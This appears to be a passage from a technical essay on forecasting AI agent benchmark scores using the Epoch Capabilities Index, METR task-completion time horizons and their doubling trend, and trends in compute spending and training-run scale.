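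### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Chatbot Arena ratings are based on visitors' judgments of chat answers, which is an odd basis for forecasting hacking or software repair. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses benchmark scores instead. It takes its equation from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, *p* = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *p* is the model's score on the benchmark, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

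Taking log-odds of both sides gives

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α(*C* − *D*).

If two models take the same benchmark, subtracting one equation from the other removes *D*, and the difference in their log-odds is α(*C*₁ − *C*₂). The benchmark therefore measures their difference in capability, in units that depend on its slope. Models that took different tests can be compared through models that took both. For example, Mixtral 8x7B scored 74% on the school-maths test GSM8K, and GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition-maths test OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4o mini connects them because it took both tests, scoring 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME.

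With many such links, a computer can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum, and a model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get a value.

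The estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Almost every model scores near zero on them, where the S-curve is flat and a wide range of difficulties fits about equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that its figures probably overstate the difficulty of these tests. If so, forecasts based on those figures would be too low.

### Converting index points into a score

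Epoch AI has published pairs of index values and scores for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the two models that fix the scale are enough for a rough conversion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, scored 1%, which is −4.60 in log-odds. GPT-5, at 150 on its medium setting, scored 25%, or −1.10. The slope is the gain in log-odds divided by the gain in index points:

α = (−1.10 + 4.60) / (150 − 130) ≈ 0.175.

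The difficulty *D* is the index value at which the log-odds are zero, which is 150 + 1.10/0.175 ≈ 156. A model at 155 should have log-odds of about −0.22 and score 44%. Moving from 150 to 155 therefore raises the score by 19 percentage points, while moving from 130 to 135 raises it by less than two.

The published 1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. The forecast for a model at 155 is 49% with the lower limit and 42% with the upper, so half a point of uncertainty at the bottom of the curve becomes several points in the middle. Fitting the curve to all the available models reduces this problem, but individual models still scatter considerably around it. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini, both on their high settings, have index values of 144.3 and 144.1. The conversion gives 11% for each, but they scored 10% and 20%. The shaded bands on Epoch AI's published curves show the uncertainty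 in the average score at each index value, so a single model can easily fall outside them.

The same arithmetic works for agents. During 2025, OSWorld's record gained 2.1 in log-odds while the highest index value rose 12.4 points, from 142.7 to 155.1, a slope of about 0.17 log-odds per index point. At that slope, the index's further rise of 7.4 points by June 2026 implies an OSWorld score of 90.3%. The official record in July was 90.2%.

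The match is less impressive than it looks, partly because scaffolded systems set some of the OSWorld records, while the index rates models. A forecaster who ignored the index and extended OSWorld's own 2025 rate of improvement for seven months would also have forecast 90.0%. When the index rises steadily, both methods extrapolate the same trend. The index can improve on a direct forecast when the benchmark has too few records to estimate its own rate of improvement, or when the rate of general progress changes and the change appears in the index first.

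### The Bayesian version

Until autumn 2026, Epoch AI estimated the index's uncertainty by bootstrapping. It drew random samples from the observed scores, refitted the index to each, and took the range of results. In data from 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had a value of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). An error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts the values of all models tested on it in the same direction, so the errors in these two values are partly shared. The overlap between their intervals therefore does not give the probability that Fable 5 is the more capable model.

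On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model. Its *Our latest work* says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the same three quantities, *C*, *D* and α. The Bayesian fit produces many plausible sets of values for them, with more sets where the values fit the data well. A forecaster can compare two AI models by calculating the share of sets in which the first has the higher *C*. To forecast a score, the forecaster calculates it from each set, and the spread of the results includes uncertainty about both the benchmark and the AI model. For a new benchmark, whose *D* and α are poorly known, the benchmark can easily account for most of that uncertainty.

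The new intervals are still conditional on the model being right, so they don't account for the possibility that capability has more than one dimension or that the trend is about to change. They also depend on how much noise the model assumes in the scores. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than random sampling of tasks would predict, especially for agents. Adding a parameter for the extra variation markedly improves the fit on both a maths test and an agentic one. An index that assumes agents' scores are as reliable as exam scores will give intervals that are too narrow for agents.

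### The trend and the break in 2024

The record score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates the rise at 14 points a year, using data from 1 September 2026, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The faster line is based on 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the slower one on ten, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line also started higher, at 137 in mid-September 2024, when the other line was at 133.

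Extended to 1 January 2027, the reasoning line reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. The interval combines the bootstrapped uncertainty about the line with the usual scatter of models around it. If the line implied a score of 50% on a benchmark as steep as OSWorld, that interval alone would correspond to scores of about 35% to 75%. Converting the index to a score adds further uncertainty.

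At the time of the analysis, the frontier was two points, or about seven weeks, below the trend because no model released between Fable 5 on 9 June and the middle of August had set a new record. That gap is within the normal scatter. By mid-November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, but the figures of 14 and 6 points predate both their release and the Bayesian revision.

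A forecaster who extended the older line at the start of September 2024 would have expected an index value of about 141 in December 2025, but the record was 155. At OSWorld's slope, an error of that size would mean forecasting a score of 50% when the actual result is 92%. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends on whether the break was real and whether it affected the benchmark being forecast.

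Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the break in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that keep getting steeper, one of which becomes infinite at a finite date. It then compared how well the curves predicted data not used to fit them, adding one model at a time and looking mainly at errors over the following six months.

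On the first three measures, two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. Epoch AI got similar results when it changed which models it included, such as by counting only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But some of the curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well on individual measures. The study is good evidence that progress has sped up since 2023, but much weaker evidence that the new trend is a straight line, as an extension to 2027 assumes.

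WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its data best throughout. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The analysis could also have missed a real acceleration, because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the break.

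The three measures that agree are also not fully independent. They rely heavily on programming and maths, and FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the ECI and the maths index. Developers have worked hard on these subjects, where a program can check the answer. The faster trend is therefore a reasonable guide for SWE-bench or OSWorld, which programs also grade. The case for assuming the same acceleration is weaker for the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whether a client would accept the work.

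### Whether agents' scores follow one factor

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe a model. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, its equation explains 71% of the variation on average, but SWE-bench Verified is among those it clearly fits poorly. There, the predictions are too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. These errors probably arise because the companies have concentrated on different skills.

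OSWorld 2.0 has a similar reversal. GPT-5.5 has a higher index value than Claude Opus 4.8 (158.7 against 157.7) but scored lower on the benchmark (13.0% against 20.6%). The index values are close enough that their order could be wrong. Even so, a forecast for OSWorld 2.0 based on GPT-5.5's result would have started well below the frontier.

Such differences tend to make frontier forecasts too low when a forecaster reads them directly off an S-curve fitted to all models. The curve predicts the score of a typical model at a given index value. The frontier score is the maximum over all laboratories, so the record usually belongs to a model that is unusually good at that benchmark for its index value. A simple correction is to measure how far above the curve past record-holders were, in log-odds, and add that amount to the forecast.

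Scaffolds cause a bigger discrepancy, because the index rates only the model, while the record score also depends on the rest of the system. On the macOS tasks, the OpenClaw scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 1.5 in log-odds. At OSWorld's slope, that gain equals almost nine index points, or more than seven months of progress at the frontier, even though the model's index value did not change.

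*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether cheap, single-answer questions can predict agentic scores, offers more encouraging evidence. The study tested 14 models on three software benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-Bench) and on GAIA, which tests general assistants. All four are agentic. It also collected the same models' answers to questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks.

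For each agentic benchmark, PACE selects some of these questions because models' results on them correlate most strongly with their agentic scores. It selects others that must also reflect the main patterns of variation across the whole pool. A linear regression then uses a model's answers to predict its agentic score. Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one model at a time, choosing the questions and fitting the regression with the remaining models, and then predicting the omitted model's score.

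The average error was under 4 percentage points, and PACE picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. One hundred questions were enough for good predictions. Running all of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $600 at the prices Song and colleagues list, while most of the ordinary questions cost less than two cents each.

This is good evidence that an agent's success depends largely on abilities that simpler tests can measure. It is not evidence for a single general factor, because PACE chooses different questions and weights for each agentic benchmark, while a general index uses the same number for all of them. Predicting the left-out model's score was also easier than forecasting, because that model came from the same small group as the others. A model released next year may combine its skills differently. With only 14 models, the regression could also have fitted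 patterns that happen to hold only within that group. PACE is better suited to estimating a newly released model's score before anyone has paid for the full test.

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are a compromise between PACE's tailored questions and a single general index. They use the same scale as the general index, so a model with a general value of 155 and a maths value of 160 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general value of 160. The cybersecurity index is a more natural starting point for forecasting Cybench scores, and it includes many tests that the general index leaves out. However, a model gets a value on one of these narrower indices only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. There is no separate index for desktop work, so a forecaster working on OSWorld 2.0 has to use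 the general index and allow for a wider error.

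## Forecasting through the length of tasks agents can finish

METR's time horizon measures an agent's capability in hours of human work. A forecaster who knows how long a benchmark's tasks take people can use the time horizon to estimate an agent's score before any agent has tried the benchmark. A value on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index, so a forecaster needs other models' results on the benchmark to convert it into a score.

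### How METR measures a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which has five steps.

1. Collect tasks that a program can grade. METR's suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they take people from one second to more than 20 hours.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human time, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
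3. Run the agent six to eight times on every task and check the runs for cheating.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. Read off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

In the notation of a research note that METR published in March 2026, the curve is

*p* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope. A task as long as the horizon has *t*/*h* = 1, which gives 50%. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* · (1/4)^(1/β).

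The 80% horizon is usually far shorter than the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio that implies a slope of about 0.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, which implies nearly the same slope.

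The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time.

An agent's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average over tasks that vary widely in how hard they are for it. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent, and an agent can score differently on two benchmarks whose tasks take humans the same time.

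### The doubling time and its revisions

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon grows exponentially:

*h*(*d*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*d*/*T*),

where *h*₀ is the horizon at the start, *d* is the number of days since then and *T* is the doubling time. METR's first paper, in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026 METR released a larger task suite and fitted the trend again. The table shows the doubling times on both suites, with the implied growth per year in brackets.

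| Models in the fit | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times) | 196 days (3.6 times) |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times) | 131 days (6.9 times) |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days (10 times) | 89 days (17 times) |

The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 105 days, for models from 2024 and 2025, which falls between the two figures in the bottom row. It also charts a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, which would be expected if spending on reinforcement learning had sped up progress only temporarily.

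The new suite made the trend steeper because it lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each. GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, and it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

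The suite also made the estimates more precise. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Of these figures, 131 days is the most reasonable default for a forecast made now. The 196-day trend includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are weak evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning, while the 89-day trend covers a short period and few models. Even the 131-day figure has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

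The Epoch index gives nearly the same pace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 130 days. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the pace, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. The rule is more useful for estimating the horizons of models that METR has not tested, such as GPT-5.5.

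### From a horizon to a score

To convert a horizon into a benchmark score, the forecaster lists how long each task takes people, uses the fitted curve to find the agent's chance of success on each one, and averages those chances. To forecast a later score, the forecaster first doubles the horizon the expected number of times.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, ranging from 15 minutes to 16 hours, and the best agent has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its chance of finishing an 8-hour task is 1/(1 + 4^0.6), or 30%. After the horizon doubles twice, to 8 hours, that chance rises to 50%.

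| Human time | Number of tasks | Success now (2-hour horizon) | Success after two doublings (8-hour horizon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 | 78% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 60% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 22% | 40% |
| **Average score** | **10** | **47%** | **65%** |

A fourfold increase in the horizon raises the score by only 18 points. Each doubling adds β ln 2, or about 0.42, to the log-odds of success on every task, so raising the chance of success on a task from 20% to 80% takes more than six doublings.

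The agent reaches 65% in under nine months if the doubling time is 131 days, and in almost thirteen months if it is 196 days. For a question that closes in exactly one year, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days give forecasts of 64%, 71% and 81%.

The forecast also depends on the slope. In the March note, METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted held-out results better than a separate slope for each model. The horizons from that fit imply a shared slope of about 0.84 instead of 0.6. With this steeper curve, the ten-task score would rise from 46% to 69% over the same two doublings.

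### Horizons on other kinds of task

The ten-task calculation assumes that METR's horizon applies to the benchmark being forecast, but three benchmarks with published human times suggest that it often does not. The forecasts in the table assume that every task has the median length and use a slope of 0.6. For the two 2026 benchmarks, they use Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, although newer models achieved those scores, so the forecasts are probably too low for those models.

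| Benchmark and date | Median human time | Horizon on METR's suite | Forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, April 2024 | 2 minutes | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | 58% | 12.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict score, June 2026 | 1.6 hours | 12 hours | 77% | 20.6% |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 11.5 hours | 12 hours | 51% | 15.8% |

All three forecasts are far too high. METR's tasks suit agents unusually well because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly need only text and code. OSWorld requires an agent to navigate a screen, and OSWorld 2.0 adds strict grading. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, similarly objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace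 workers. This is a strong objection to treating a horizon as a measure of job skills, but a forecaster can adjust for how a benchmark's tasks differ from METR's.

Forecasters usually estimate a separate time horizon for the benchmark, then apply METR's doubling time of 131 days to it. On OSWorld 2.0, a score of 20.6% on tasks of 1.6 hours implies a horizon of about 10 minutes. One doubling would raise the score to 28% around the start of November 2026, and a second would raise it to 37% in March 2027. The record reached 32.0% in the autumn, slightly ahead of that schedule.

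This correction assumes that horizons in different fields grow at similar rates even when their levels differ. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, and it expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. But the same growth in the horizon can raise different scores by different amounts. OSWorld's record gained 2.1 in log-odds during 2025, or 0.75 per doubling at 131 days each. This is well above the 0.42 from METR's curve, perhaps partly because developers were improving scaffolds for desktop work as well as the models. A forecaster with scores from two models of known horizon can measure the gain per doubling directly. The calculation is then the same as with the capability index, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the index value.

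The best evidence on work outside benchmarks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents completed its researchers' own tasks. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we take the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, METR's equation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The fit is weak because it uses only two points per curve, and researchers may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some progress. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

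Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same company's data. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's suite are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's figures are compatible with this. The curve through them is shallower in October than in March, so the 50% horizon rises much more than the 80% one. Scores on a benchmark that demands reliable work may therefore rise more slowly than a forecast based on the 50% horizon suggests.

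### How well METR can measure the horizon

By early 2026 the strongest agents were completing some of the longest tasks in the suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Without enough tasks that an agent fails, it is hard to locate its horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

The intervals became very wide as a result. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper limit is 3.7 doublings above the lower one, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The central estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval is too wide to tell how much of the jump was real.

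In May 2026, METR added an estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%. He is right about the second point, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about 4 hours. A forecaster could track the 80% horizon instead, but it is more sensitive to the choice of curve.

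Occasional failures on very easy tasks are the main reason for this sensitivity. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve flattens to account for them, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR tested the effect by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. With reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. METR had also found a mistake in its fitting code that month, and correcting it reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

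A few tasks can have a similar effect. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

Many of the human times are also uncertain. METR timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR is also more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

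Errors in the recorded human times affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons. If every task took half as long as recorded, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a reason to estimate a benchmark's horizon separately and take only the doubling time from METR. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizon has been growing faster than the trend shows.

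Equal doublings of the time horizon may not be equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models and let the data determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the standard curves. A forecast that adds 0.42 in log-odds for every doubling will overstate the gain while the horizon passes through the flat range and understate it afterwards. OSWorld 2.0's implied horizon of 10 minutes is in the flat range, if the pattern carries over to desktop work.

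### New measures in 2026

METR has tried a measure that does not require ever longer tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful improvements. These results come from one contest, so they are not yet enough to establish a trend.

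A larger revision followed on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and argue that the models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

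In one of the new tasks, models design an evaluation of AI and METR's researchers grade it. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

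## Compute spending

Compute, the amount of calculation that chips perform, has the best public figures of the inputs that could warn of a change in these trends. But investment passes through several stages before it can raise a score. Cloud companies build data centres and fill them with chips, AI developers rent some of those chips, and each developer divides its share among experiments, training and serving customers. Each stage takes time, and at each one some of the money goes to purposes other than improving models.

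### From capital spending to a developer's chips

The largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the whole year and over $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this money buys no computing power now, because it pays for data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity or for maintaining existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

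Computing power grows faster than spending because chips improve each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending grows about 70% a year and that computing power per dollar improves about 30% a year. At those rates, the computing power bought each year is about 2.2 times that of the year before. Actual sales have grown slightly faster, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

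Chips take time to install after they are sold. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

The five best-equipped frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) probably used less than half of the running total. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose social-media posts. A frontier developer can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts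 this to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a fourfold increase each year, while the world's total stock tripled in 2025.

A developer's own compute bill is a better guide than hyperscalers' capital spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The third-quarter figure is consistent with Anthropic's accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of $18.8 billion. Subtracting $8.95 billion for the first half leaves about $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

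Compute spending is an imperfect measure of computing power because prices change. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and usually pays more per unit for extra capacity at short notice.

The growth rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Agentic inference capacity, the ability to run finished models as agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why the two can differ. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights and the stored conversation from memory. Agents' conversations are long, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed, and memory speed has been growing faster.

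The world's inference capacity doesn't directly limit record benchmark scores, since a run of SWE-bench Verified can cost as little as $600. Capacity matters more for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time attempting practice tasks.

### How developers divide their compute

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion on serving free users. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and its own use of Claude. That last category grew about fivefold in a year, while the total bill grew 3.8-fold. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so it would have spent less of the same total on research.

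AI developers spend most of their R&D compute on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models rather than on the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. If Anthropic's share resembled OpenAI's, final training runs would account for about 6% of its total compute spending.

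Research spending outside the final training run also raises effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), because experiments lead to better algorithms. But a developer could double its budget for the final run without spending more in total, and outsiders might not find out for a year.

Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold, although the demand figure is very uncertain. Anthropic told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. Anthropic may therefore use new chips to serve customers rather than to train a better model.

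Installation takes one or two quarters, and Denain and Wu allow another quarter between spending on research compute and releasing the resulting models. Chips sold today are therefore unlikely to affect a released model for six to nine months, and spending on new buildings takes longer. A jump in capital spending announced in December 2026 is very weak evidence about a benchmark score in June 2027.

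### The largest training runs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2026, the largest known training run was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). If the trend had continued, the largest run would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then.

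Leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use to train their models, so there may be larger training runs than those publicly known. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, guessed in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The group described its uncertainty as extremely wide.

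A chip shortage is unlikely to explain any pause. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. One Anthropic site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 30% of full speed for 90 days, the site could perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about three times the compute used to train Grok 4.

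Developers may have had better uses for their chips than very large training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a lot of compute to find better training methods before they commit to a large run. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements. So even when outsiders know the size of the largest run, it is a poor guide to the next record score.

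### What more training compute buys

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured the return on training compute using two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated each model's time horizon, mainly from its scores on other benchmarks, and plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute. The points lay close to straight lines over about four orders of magnitude, with a slope of about 0.45.

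At that slope, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, or about one and a half doublings. On METR's curve, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.42 to the log-odds of the score, so a score of 50% would rise to 65%. Doubling the compute would raise it only to about 55%. Returns may diminish further, because the lines flattened slightly for the largest models. Adjusting for how efficiently the developers had balanced model size and training data removed only some of the flattening. Both families are also older than today's agents and were trained with much less reinforcement learning.

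For reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-curve,

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*),

where *C* is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the highest score that the training method can reach, *C*mid is the compute that gets halfway there and *B* sets the steepness. Suppose a model starts at 20%, the limit is 60% and *B* is 1. At *C*mid the model scores 40%. Three successive doublings of compute then bring it to 47%, 52% and 56%, so each doubling buys less than the one before.

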